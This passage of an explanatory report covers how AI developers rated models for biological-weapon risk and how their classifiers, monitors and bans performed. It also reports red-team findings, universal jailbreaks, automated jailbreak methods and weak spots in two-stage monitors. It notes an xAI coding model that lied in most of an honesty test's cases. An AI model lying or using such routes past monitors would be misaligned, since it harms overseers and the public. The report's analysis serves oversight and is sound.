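| Programming a laboratory robot | 0.15 | 0.22 |
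| Long-form plasmid design | 0.825 | 0.830 |

On the first four tests, GPT-5 averaged 44.6% and o3 averaged 43.7%. SecureBio also questioned the two models by hand and called them broadly similar in capability. If GPT-5 warranted a High designation on these results, o3 had warranted one too. The similarity does not mean that GPT-5 was harmless, because both models scored well above human experts on the three tests for which SecureBio reported an expert score.

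### How the safeguards work

OpenAI worked with biosecurity specialists to map the steps an attacker would have to complete, and concluded that the attacker would need to keep questioning a model for weeks or months. Like Anthropic, it therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks. OpenAI sorted biological content into three classes. Weaponisation covers help that has almost no legitimate use. High-risk dual-use biology covers practical help with making, modifying or spreading an agent that can replicate itself, which a vaccine researcher might also need. Low-risk dual-use biology covers general explanations.

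**Model training.** OpenAI trained the models to refuse every request in the weaponisation class and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. It tested this training alone on prompts from biologists who had tried to get forbidden answers out of a model, and on a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic. The figures are the share of safe answers.

| Model | Biologists' prompts | Prompts resembling real traffic |
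|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 77.9% | 90.5% |
| o3 | 82.9% | 89.9% |
| ChatGPT agent | 87.9% | 96.9% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 95.7% |

**Monitors.** Two further models check the traffic, including the user's messages, the model's tool use and its final answers. The first is a fast classifier that scans all of the traffic and detects only whether the content concerns biology. Biology content goes to a slower reasoning model, which classifies it into one of the three classes and determines whether the user may see it. This saves money because the more expensive model reads only a small part of the traffic, but anything the first model misses never reaches the second.

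OpenAI reported each monitor's recall, the share of relevant content it catches, and its precision, the share of flagged content that belongs in the category. The classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. The reasoning monitor had a recall of 83.8% and a precision of 64.7% on a deliberately hard set of borderline cases and jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version. About a third of what it flagged in that set was therefore harmless. OpenAI accepted these false alarms in order to catch more of the dangerous content.

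ChatGPT agent gave an unsafe answer to 12.1% of the biologists' prompts. If the two monitors together catch 0.960 × 0.838, or about 80%, of unsafe answers, roughly 2.4% of such prompts would still produce an unsafe answer that reaches the user. The true figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI tested the model and the two monitors on different material, and because a trick that works on the model may also work on a monitor.

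Even so, the result is far below the standard Heidecke set in June, when he said that one failure in 100,000 would not be good enough and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". He was counting on people to quickly catch what the software missed.

**Account enforcement.** Automated systems and human reviewers, including specialists in biological threats, look for users who are trying to build a weapon. OpenAI can ban these users, tries to stop them from returning under new accounts, and may tell the police in extreme cases. Account enforcement matters because an attacker who needs many answers will usually trigger many blocks. To test the process, OpenAI ran two days of its testers' traffic through it. Every active tester was queued for human review, and staff banned them all. The test was easy because the testers were trying to break the rules as often as they could.

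GPT-5 was the first model treated as High that OpenAI offered through its API, which lets other companies build the model into their own products. This made enforcement harder because OpenAI may not know who those companies' users are. OpenAI introduced an optional identifier that developers could use to show which end user had sent a request, and said it might cut off developers who refused to use it after repeated harmful requests. OpenAI can also hold back an answer until the monitors have checked it. It still screens the traffic of customers whose data it has agreed not to keep.

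OpenAI was building a trusted-access programme for vetted organisations in areas such as biodefence and the life sciences. Members would get detailed answers on dual-use topics, but OpenAI would still block help with weaponisation. OpenAI acknowledged that the safety of the whole system would then depend partly on how well members protected their own access.

OpenAI said it protects the model weights by restricting access, hardening its systems, controlling outgoing data and monitoring for theft, with teams that watch for outside attackers and disloyal staff. It gave no further detail in either system card and did not say whether these measures met a defined standard for High models. Anthropic had published a description of whom its ASL-3 security was meant to stop, which gave critics a specific claim to dispute.

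### What outside testers found before launch

OpenAI had outside groups attack the safeguards before both releases. For ChatGPT agent, 16 people with PhDs relevant to biosafety made 179 submissions, each containing one or more conversations, and 16 of the submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its rules allowed the content. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, spent 40 hours testing the product and found three weaknesses that let attacks through some layers of the safeguards but not all. FAR.AI thought the system relied heavily on one kind of monitoring, which could become a single point of failure, but found the system more resistant to attack than comparable models it had tested.

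The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had more success against the safeguards. OpenAI gave it information that ordinary attackers would not have, including the monitors' written reasoning and the text of its content policy. Over four rounds, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent. OpenAI patched all seven and said that it would send the updated system back for further testing. At launch, the public did not know how hard it would be to find another universal attack.

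The testing of GPT-5 was larger:

- Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours attacking the API and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI judged that three contained information of practical use for making a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked those three.
- Participants on a public platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts, of which 277 succeeded, or 0.98%. OpenAI reviewed 60 of the successes. It found that its monitor would have blocked 58 and that the other two were grading errors.
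- FAR.AI spent 80 hours and found several partial weaknesses. It also found one possible route past the monitors, but the answers it produced were much worse.
- The UK AI Security Institute found several ways past the model's own refusals, and one jailbreak that got past every layer.

OpenAI was still patching that last jailbreak when it published the card. It argued that anyone developing such an attack would set off many warnings and end up banned. This is probably true of an attacker who starts from scratch on a single account, but the argument is weaker for someone who copies a finished jailbreak or spreads the work over many accounts.

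After the July launch, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gave OpenAI a favourable review in Nikki Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*. Teran praised the company for taking precautions without definitive evidence of danger, publishing a detailed account and letting outsiders test the system. She thought the real test would be how the protections performed over the following months. She left open how well the system would resist jailbreaks, how trusted access would balance research against security, how OpenAI would vet researchers, and how fast it could detect and stop an attacker.

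Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised several developers' tests in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, was less impressed and considered the safeguards only moderately robust. He noted that OpenAI was for the first time arguing that a model was safe because of its safeguards rather than because it lacked dangerous abilities. He thought the weakest assumption was that users could not keep a jailbreak working. He also doubted that bans would achieve much, because a banned user can open another account. OpenAI did not report whether banned testers in its enforcement test could get back in, so its evidence does not settle the point.

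### The test of the open-weight models

None of these monitors or bans can protect a model that people can run and retrain on their own computers. OpenAI therefore asked how dangerous someone could make gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to build that worst-case version itself from gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

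They imagined an attacker who had strong technical skills, good training software and a computing budget of several million dollars, but who could not have built such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, in two ways. They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to almost zero. They also trained it to use a web browser and to do well on biology tasks, with extra practice at correcting laboratory protocols because it lagged furthest behind experts at that task.

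The resulting model beat o3 by one point on tacit knowledge but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other biology tests. It scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA and below the 80th-percentile expert's score of 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench. Wallace and colleagues found that it performed about as well as o3 on average on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports SecureBio's overall verdict slightly differently, stating that the model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

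OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High even after this training. The company also decided that the release would not make open-weight models in general much more dangerous. On most tests, at least one of three Chinese models (DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) already scored close to gpt-oss. OpenAI had not given those models the same harmful training, so the comparison probably understated what they could do and overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

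This was a far more serious test than checking whether the released model refuses harmful requests, which Wallace and colleagues say was the usual practice for open-weight models. OpenAI also asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked most urgent. As a result, it added a troubleshooting test and more training on protocols.

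The test still gives only a lower bound, because Wallace and colleagues used a fairly small set of training data and simple tools, and did not try giving the model back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training. Their study supported the release, but among its limitations they warned that a series of open-weight releases could gradually push the frontier to High, even if no single release added much. OpenAI had used the same accumulation argument three weeks earlier to designate ChatGPT agent as High.

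### Why these models and not o3

Stein-Perlman observed that ChatGPT agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. He agreed with OpenAI that the agent might be dangerous, but argued that OpenAI had never ruled this out for o3 either. The o3 model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI had not explained why it thought such a model could not meaningfully help a novice.

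| Model | Biology results compared with o3 | Could OpenAI monitor its use? | Treated as High? |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (April) | | Yes, with early versions of the safeguards by June | No |
| ChatGPT agent (July) | Similar, but better at finding and combining sources | Yes | Yes |
| gpt-oss after harmful training (August) | Similar or slightly worse | No | No |
| GPT-5 (August) | Similar | Yes | Yes |

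Greater capability partly explains the July decision, since SecureBio found that ChatGPT agent was better at research. It does not explain the August decision. If OpenAI had set the threshold just above o3's capability, GPT-5 would have been roughly at that threshold.

ChatGPT agent's combination of tools is a more promising explanation for its High designation. A model that can search, read, run code and act on websites in one session may save an attacker considerable work, even if it has no more biological knowledge than o3. But deep research could already carry out long searches in February, and OpenAI had rated it Medium. OpenAI also designated GPT-5 High without claiming that it had any such advantage over o3.

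In all four cases, OpenAI's decision on whether to designate the model High is consistent with whether its safeguards were ready. In April, OpenAI was still developing them. By July it had tried them on o3 and could apply them to ChatGPT agent, and in August it reused the same monitors for GPT-5. The safeguards could never be ready for gpt-oss because they do not work on downloaded weights. A High designation would have required OpenAI to sufficiently minimise the risk some other way or withhold the model, and Wallace and colleagues wrote that safe open releases at that level would probably need new methods.

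Four cases cannot prove that this was the reason. OpenAI could reasonably answer that its confidence had fallen gradually, that some model had to be the first treated as High, and that it had announced the change in June, before it had to decide on any of these models. It could add that designating o3 as High would have changed little by then, because early versions of the safeguards already covered it. But OpenAI did not revise its view of o3. On 5 August it used o3 as a benchmark for gpt-oss because it had judged o3 to be below High, and two days later it treated as High a model that SecureBio could barely tell apart from o3.

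The tests OpenAI used to place gpt-oss below High would also have placed the two designated models, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, below it. OpenAI's main evidence was that gpt-oss was weak at correcting laboratory protocols, which ProtocolQA tests. One reviewer had suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it as a required part of the assessment. ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 also scored below the median expert on ProtocolQA. OpenAI treated the lack of definitive evidence as a reason for caution with those two models, but treated similar results as grounds for making gpt-oss public, even though it could not recall or monitor the model after release.

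## 2025: Google's early-warning alerts and models released without a designation

Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether to treat a new model as dangerous, but Google DeepMind's policy includes an intermediate alert for models that may be approaching a Critical Capability Level (CCL). In 2025 the company reported alerts for cyberattack and for CBRN weapons, but did not find that any model had reached a CCL. xAI, Meta and DeepSeek also released models that year without a designation. Some of these models had weak safeguards, which limited what other companies' precautions could achieve.

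### How an alert works

Google DeepMind sets each alert threshold far enough below its CCL to allow for progress between rounds of testing. To use invented numbers, if a CCL corresponded to a score of 80 and new models gained at most 15 points between rounds, the alert threshold would be 65 or lower. This works only if capabilities grow fairly smoothly, so the company also tests any model that looks like an exceptional advance.

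The response plan that follows an alert does not have to include any particular safeguard by a particular date. Google DeepMind says in version 3.0 of its framework that the plan may only add more tests if the model is still far from the CCL. Anthropic, by contrast, must apply stronger safeguards to any model it cannot show to be below the capability threshold.

Google DeepMind reached these conclusions in 2025:

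| Model | Cyberattack | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | Alert reached, below the CCL | Below the alert |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | Alert reached, below the CCL | Alert reached, CCL not ruled out |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November) | Alert reached, below the CCL | Below the alert, under a new definition |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and cyberattack

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025. About two weeks later, Fortune (2025) reported that the company had not published a safety report, which critics considered a breach of its public commitments.

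When the company did publish its results, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. A model reaches that CCL if its help cuts the cost of high-impact cyberattacks by at least 90% compared with using the AI tools of 2024.

The evidence came from about 50 hacking challenges that cover finding targets, building and using tools, and avoiding detection. Twelve are difficult enough to test an experienced professional. The March version of the model solved four of these, and a June version solved six, according to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the technical report on the model family. Google DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 10 to 50 attempts succeeded.

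The company concluded that the model was below the CCL because it still failed many of the hard challenges, but thought a revised version might reach it within months. It planned to test more often and sped up its work on safeguards. It did not publish the scores that would trigger the alert or indicate the CCL, so outsiders could not tell how close the model was to either.

### Deep Think and CBRN weapons

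In the same technical report, Google DeepMind wrote that its models were unlikely to reach any other CCL before the next regular round of tests. On 1 August it released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. The company ran its full set of tests on this model because it differed so much from Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), the model had reached the alert threshold for CBRN Uplift Level 1, and the company could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL itself.

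The alert system gave no advance warning in this case. Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CBRN alert threshold, and a few months later Deep Think may have reached the CCL. Google DeepMind noticed only because of its rule about testing exceptional advances.

The assessment relied mainly on expert opinion. Eight internal and seven outside experts worked through attack scenarios from the perspective of an attacker with few resources. They estimated how much the model would raise the attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. Their estimates of the chance of success without the model varied, but they thought the model gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

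The other tests were less informative. Deep Think scored higher than earlier Gemini models on three sets of multiple-choice questions, but Google DeepMind regards such knowledge as necessary but not sufficient for causing severe harm. On open-ended questions, Deep Think often gave more detailed answers but did not consistently get past all the main bottlenecks. The company had described Gemini 2.5 Pro in almost the same words, so this result does not explain why Deep Think reached the alert and 2.5 Pro did not.

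Google DeepMind launched Deep Think with additional safeguards. Measures in the model and the surrounding software block dangerous answers, and rate limits slow down anyone trying to collect them. Automated systems review usage afterwards and pass suspicious cases to human reviewers, and the company can disable the accounts of serious offenders. An internal council reviewed a safety case before the launch, although the company had not found that the model had reached the CCL. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reported that only subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the model, and that their daily requests were limited.

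The company published no figures on how well these safeguards worked. Zach Stein-Perlman complained in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that it had not even said whether it used classifiers to block harmful answers.

Stein-Perlman also thought Google DeepMind's security was too weak. RAND, a policy research institute, ranks security for model weights from level 1 to level 5, and Google DeepMind applied level 2, which its framework recommends for this CCL. Stein-Perlman believed the company met that level but argued that current models needed level 3, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. The company reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model are unlikely to be highly capable thieves. That does not answer his concern, because one person could steal the weights and another could use them to build the weapon.

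### Gemini 3 Pro

Google DeepMind resolved its uncertainty about Deep Think in November, when its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that further analysis had confirmed the model was below the CCL. The company did not include that analysis in the report or explain whether it had used the original definition of the CCL or the one it adopted in September.

Under the new definition, a model reaches the CCL if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" in reference scenarios. The company said the definition focuses on likely real-world harm rather than capability in isolation.

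By that standard, Gemini 3 Pro did not even reach the alert threshold for CBRN weapons. Yet it scored significantly higher than Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a set of laboratory research questions that Anthropic had also used, and about the same on the Virology Capabilities Test. Google DeepMind argued that the model mostly saved time. Its answers were generally accurate but lacked the detail an attacker with few resources would need. Outside testers found that it gave little help to people with less technical training and sometimes hindered them.

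The new definition may well be better, since knowledge tests are a poor guide to whether someone could build a weapon. But because the definition and the tests changed at the same time, the published results do not show why Google DeepMind was less concerned about the newer model. The company kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cyberattack challenges. It found shortcuts on two of them, though Google DeepMind's experts thought it could probably have solved both as intended. The company still placed the model below the cyberattack CCL because it failed all 13 of a new set of challenges, each simulating a complete attack.

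That is good evidence that Gemini 3 Pro could not carry out a serious attack alone. It is weaker evidence about uplift, which the CCL concerns, because a human attacker could do the steps the model cannot. A score of 0 out of 13 does not show how many steps the model completed in each attack or how much work it would have saved an attacker. The company called the results preliminary and said it hoped to publish more.

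### Whether an alert is better than a precautionary designation

The main advantage of an alert is that it lets a company announce that a model is approaching a threshold without implying that the model may have crossed it. OpenAI lost one way to do this when it dropped its Medium rating. A precautionary designation puts a model that may be harmless in the same category as one known to be dangerous, and the label will become less informative if companies apply it to every new model. An alert can also prompt a company to start building safeguards while there is still time.

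However, a developer can also use an alert to put off a decision. From March to November, Google DeepMind's models stayed above the cyber alert threshold but below the CCL, while their score on the hard challenges rose from four to eleven. In that period the company redefined the CCL and introduced a harder test. Both changes may have been improvements, and a test needs replacing once a model has almost completed it. But the company had not published a score for the CCL, so outsiders could not tell what result would have led it to declare that a model had reached the CCL.

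In biology, the two designs led to almost the same result. Google DeepMind could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the CCL, so it added safeguards and had its council review a safety case. Anthropic had done much the same for Claude Opus 4 under a different name. In November, Google DeepMind described "cannot rule out being at the CCL" as a formal category, which is effectively a precautionary designation.

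An alert is therefore useful before a precautionary designation but a poor replacement for one, because it lets the company decide when to apply safeguards. The Abu Dhabi company G42 has a stricter rule on paper. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its commitment to have the safeguards for each threshold in place before a model reaches it. Google DeepMind tightened a different rule in version 3.0, which it updated in April 2026. The company must now approve a safety case before any external release of a model that has reached a CCL, whereas version 2.0 required this only before general availability.

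### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Musk described the model at the launch as "Ph.D. level in everything", according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The company published no system card, although it had signed the Seoul commitments, which include openness about capabilities and risk assessments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, quoted an adviser to xAI, Dan Hendrycks, as saying that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results.

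xAI published the results six weeks after the launch, in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025). On the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test, Grok 4 scored 60% through the API and 71% in the consumer version, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists. On BioLP-bench, which tests the ability to find errors in laboratory protocols, it scored 47% through the API and 44% in the consumer version, compared with 38.4% for experts. SecureBio had measured GPT-5 at 40.6% on the text-only virology questions. If the two sets of results are comparable, Grok 4 did much better on the virology test than GPT-5, which OpenAI treated as High.

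xAI called biology its area of highest concern and said it had deployed filters against help with biological and chemical weapons. It concluded that Grok 4 presented a low overall risk of misuse. That conclusion depended on the safeguards, and there is reason to doubt that they worked at first. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, Stein-Perlman wrote that Grok 4 had no meaningful guardrails when it came out in July. The week after xAI published the card, it still answered a direct request for instructions to make the nerve agent sarin. It began refusing soon afterwards. xAI's card reports that the model answered at most 1% of harmful requests even with jailbreaks, but Stein-Perlman suspected that the company had used unrealistic test questions.

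xAI could not have made a designation like Anthropic's because its policy had no capability threshold for biology. In its Risk Management Framework, published with the card, xAI (2025) requires models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February, had suggested a limit of 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test as an example, when the best models already scored 35.4%. Stein-Perlman found it unclear whether the draft's limits applied before or after safeguards. xAI dropped them in the final version.

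A rule about safeguards alone has some merit, because a company that protects every model does not need to detect danger first and avoids the arguments over thresholds that complicated the decisions on o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. But a limit of 1 in 20 is weak protection against a persistent user. If the model answered a random 5% of attempts, someone who tried 14 wordings of a question would have about an even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51). If all the failures came from one jailbreak, anyone who knew it could get every answer. xAI did not specify whether the limit applied to jailbroken models, and it published no red-teaming of its safeguards.

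It is also unclear how strictly xAI holds itself to its limits. Its framework requires a model's lying rate to be below 50% on a test of honesty under pressure. A week later, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied in 71.9% of cases. The company argued that few people would use it as a general assistant, but the framework made no exception for such models.

xAI kept filters for biological and chemical weapons in later models, according to xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025). In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reported that its input filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge, and said it might add real-time monitoring.

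### Meta and DeepSeek

Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek released the weights of leading models in 2025, including Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1. As with gpt-oss, classifiers and account bans could protect only the versions the developers ran themselves.

According to METR's December 2025 list, Meta had a published safety policy but DeepSeek did not, so DeepSeek had no public threshold that its models could cross. Less is known about either company's models than about Grok 4. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of human uplift trials listed none for Meta, DeepSeek or xAI. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*, named Meta and DeepSeek among the companies that customarily publish safety evaluations with their models. He added that DeepSeek's R1 was easy to jailbreak but Grok 4 was worse because it often did not need a jailbreak.

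OpenAI had found that the best of three Chinese open-weight models, including R1, scored close to gpt-oss on most biology tests. These models may have been less capable than Claude Opus 4 or GPT-5, but nobody could withdraw them once their weights had been released.

The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave DeepSeek a failing grade. It warned that the comparison was partly unfair, because the index rewarded self-governance, which is less common in Chinese companies, and because China already regulated advanced AI while the United States and Britain had no equivalent law. A year later, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that DeepSeek and xAI had failed, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth, and Anthropic had come first with only a C+.

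### What one company's safeguards can achieve

By late August 2025, four companies were relying on safeguards to make their most capable models safe in biology. Stein-Perlman compared what they had disclosed:

| Developer | Evidence that safeguards against misuse work | Claimed protection of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Decent | Against most attackers, including organised criminals, but not insiders with access to systems that process weights |
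| OpenAI | Decent | Sufficient, with no attackers named |
| Google DeepMind | Almost none | RAND level 2 |
| xAI | Refusal rates that he considered dubious | Against "a motivated non-state actor", which he considered very implausible |

These differences matter because an attacker can choose the model with the weakest safeguards. In Anthropic's acquisition-planning trial, average scores were 25% with the internet alone, 42% with Sonnet 4 and 63% with Opus 4. If Opus 4's safeguards worked perfectly and no other model were available, they would remove its entire 38-point gain over the internet alone. They would remove only 21 points if an attacker could switch to an unprotected model as good as Sonnet 4, and none if a rival offered an unprotected model as good as Opus 4.

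Not every attacker would switch. Some will use whichever chatbot they already know and may give up after a refusal, and others may not know which model gives reliable answers. If only half found the equally good rival, Opus 4's safeguards would still remove half the total uplift. But Anthropic and OpenAI designed their safeguards for an attacker who works for weeks or months, which is plenty of time to try other models.

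Safeguards on the most capable models can still gain time. Until an unprotected model catches up, attackers have to use less capable ones, and governments and DNA suppliers can use the delay to prepare. The delay could be short. Only seven weeks after Anthropic activated ASL-3, xAI released Grok 4, which had expert-level virology scores and, by Stein-Perlman's account, no meaningful guardrails.

Weak safeguards at one company can also lower the standard at others. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind lists the protections on other public models among the factors it may consider in a safety case. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing another like it adds little risk. Google DeepMind did not attach the conditions, such as public disclosure, that OpenAI placed on its similar clause.

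The argument about added risk is sound for any single release, but if every company relies on it, none has a reason to be the first to improve. Google DeepMind acknowledges the difficulty in the same framework, writing that its safeguards would effectively protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection".

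## May 2025 to late 2026: how well the safeguards have held

When Anthropic and OpenAI released their first designated models, almost all the evidence for the safeguards came from pre-launch tests. Testers have kept finding universal jailbreaks since then, although on some models this now takes them much longer. Anthropic has rebuilt its classifiers, and the new versions cost far less to run. In its most serious known lapse, which did not involve a jailbreak, Anthropic left its biological classifiers switched off for 11 months on platforms that about 50,000 contractors used.

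Most of the public record concerns Anthropic. When the company disclosed that lapse in August 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders therefore know much less about how OpenAI's safeguards have performed since launch.

### What government testers found

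The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests safeguards for both companies. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute said it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested.

For some models, jailbreaks had become harder to find. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak to the older system, while the newer one took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute did not name the systems, so readers cannot tell which company made the improvement.

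UK AISI expected a novice to need far longer than the seven hours these testers took. The testers are much more skilled than the novices in the companies' threat models, and they also get help that attackers do not. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that the company gave government testers direct access to the classifiers' scores, which let them refine their attacks.

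Anthropic had originally argued that a jailbreak often makes a model less useful. UK AISI's findings weaken that argument, because its jailbreaks extracted forbidden information that was almost as accurate as a similar model without safeguards would give. In Anthropic's own later tests, one jailbreak cut Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2% to 32.3%, but another cut it only to 49%. The researchers concluded that attackers could probably develop jailbreaks that reduce the model's performance less.

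Protection also varied across systems and subjects. Basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems, and safeguards were often much easier to bypass for requests outside biology. More capable models were not reliably safer. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. UK AISI concluded that the strength of a safeguard depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into it.

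### How Anthropic rebuilt its classifiers

In January 2026, Sharma and colleagues followed up their original classifier paper with *Constitutional Classifiers++*, whose lead authors were Hoagy Cunningham and Jerry Wei. The new system replaces the original pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt, context that the old output classifier lacked.

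The exchange classifier was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run. To reduce the cost, the researchers split the work into two stages. A cheap check screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users, because an alarm only triggers the second stage. OpenAI had used two stages since launching ChatGPT agent, but its first stage detects only whether the topic is biology.

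In the final version, the low-compute check is a linear probe. A language model computes many internal values, called activations, for each token it processes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and sums the results into a score, *z*, which is high if the exchange looks harmful. This takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the activations. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

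A single odd token can produce a high score, so during training the researchers average the scores over 16 tokens. They then minimise

*L* = Σₜ *w*ₜ × BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*ₜ)), where *w*ₜ = exp(*z̄*ₜ) ÷ Σₛ exp(*z̄*ₛ)

Here *z̄*ₜ is the averaged score at token *t*, σ turns it into a probability, and *y* is 1 if the whole exchange is harmful and 0 otherwise. BCE, which the original classifiers also used, is the penalty for wrong estimates.

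The weights *w*ₜ are new. Many harmful answers open in the same way as harmless ones. If every token counts equally, training pushes the probe to give these openings high scores. With the weights, tokens that score low count for very little, so the probe can give a harmless opening a low score and raise the score when the harm appears. Training still penalizes confident false alarms heavily.

On real traffic, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier. The system then combined the two scores, giving the probe's slightly more weight. This worked better than using either score alone because the probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes.

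To compare the versions, the researchers paid people to try to make each one answer eight forbidden questions. The researchers counted a serious flaw whenever an attack got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious flaws | Attack queries | Flaws per million queries | Computing cost (original = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
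|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Four of the attacks on the original pair worked on all eight questions, and these took 27 hours on average to develop. One attack on the exchange classifier also worked on all eight, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found such an attack on either two-stage system, and testers spent about 1,736 hours on the version with the probe. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version without the probe, using automated tools and considerable effort.

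If the original pair added 23.7% to computing costs, as Anthropic's 2025 research version did, the final system would add less than 1%.

The gain in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the original rate, 198,000 queries would be expected to reveal about 3.7 serious flaws. If flaws turn up at random, there is about a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the final system's result could be luck. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had 8 flaws in 993,000 queries, less than half the original rate. Chance alone would produce a count that low less than 5% of the time. This comparison is also inexact, because the researchers changed the questions and the rewards partway through.

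### What the classifiers cost biologists

In the new paper, the final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the original pair's 0.073% but slightly more than the two intermediate systems. Sharma and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% they had reported in 2025, which suggests a larger drop of almost nine-tenths.

A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000, which most users would never notice. Biologists are likely to notice it much more, because the refusals fall mainly on questions like theirs. If one request in 200 concerned biology (an invented figure) and all the refusals fell on those requests, one biology request in ten would be refused. The probe may make this worse, since on its own it flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifiers did.

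Anthropic still exempts vetted customers from the classifiers, and The Next Web reports that in 2026 it loosened the biology safeguards on one public model. Both measures ease the burden on researchers, but they also give an attacker more to gain from posing as a researcher or choosing the less restricted model.

### Automated attacks

Testers usually measure a safeguard by how many hours a skilled person needs to beat it. This measure is becoming less useful. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

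Anthropic then built an automated attacker of its own. According to an October update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company compared this system with the bug bounties it had run on its biological classifiers between April and September. Across eight questions and three generations of classifiers, the system beat the best human entry in 23 of 24 comparisons and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

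Automating the search lets Anthropic now find weaknesses faster and fix them before release. But in May 2025 the company was confident in its safeguards partly because few people had the skill and patience to find a universal jailbreak, and someone who can automate the search needs computing power instead. Outsiders would probably do worse than Anthropic, which knows how its own classifiers work. The company also compared results question by question, so the figures do not show whether any single attack worked on all eight questions.

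Testers also lack a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which makes it hard to compare a count from a company's bounty programme with one from a government institute. Anthropic acknowledged the lack of a common scale in 2026 when it proposed one, mainly for cyberattacks.

### Eleven months without the classifiers

Anthropic pays outside contractors to talk to its models and judge the answers. In its August 2026 Risk Report, the company disclosed that its blocking classifiers had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed them, until April 2026. In that time, about 50,000 people had around 133 million exchanges with the models. The Next Web reports that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging.

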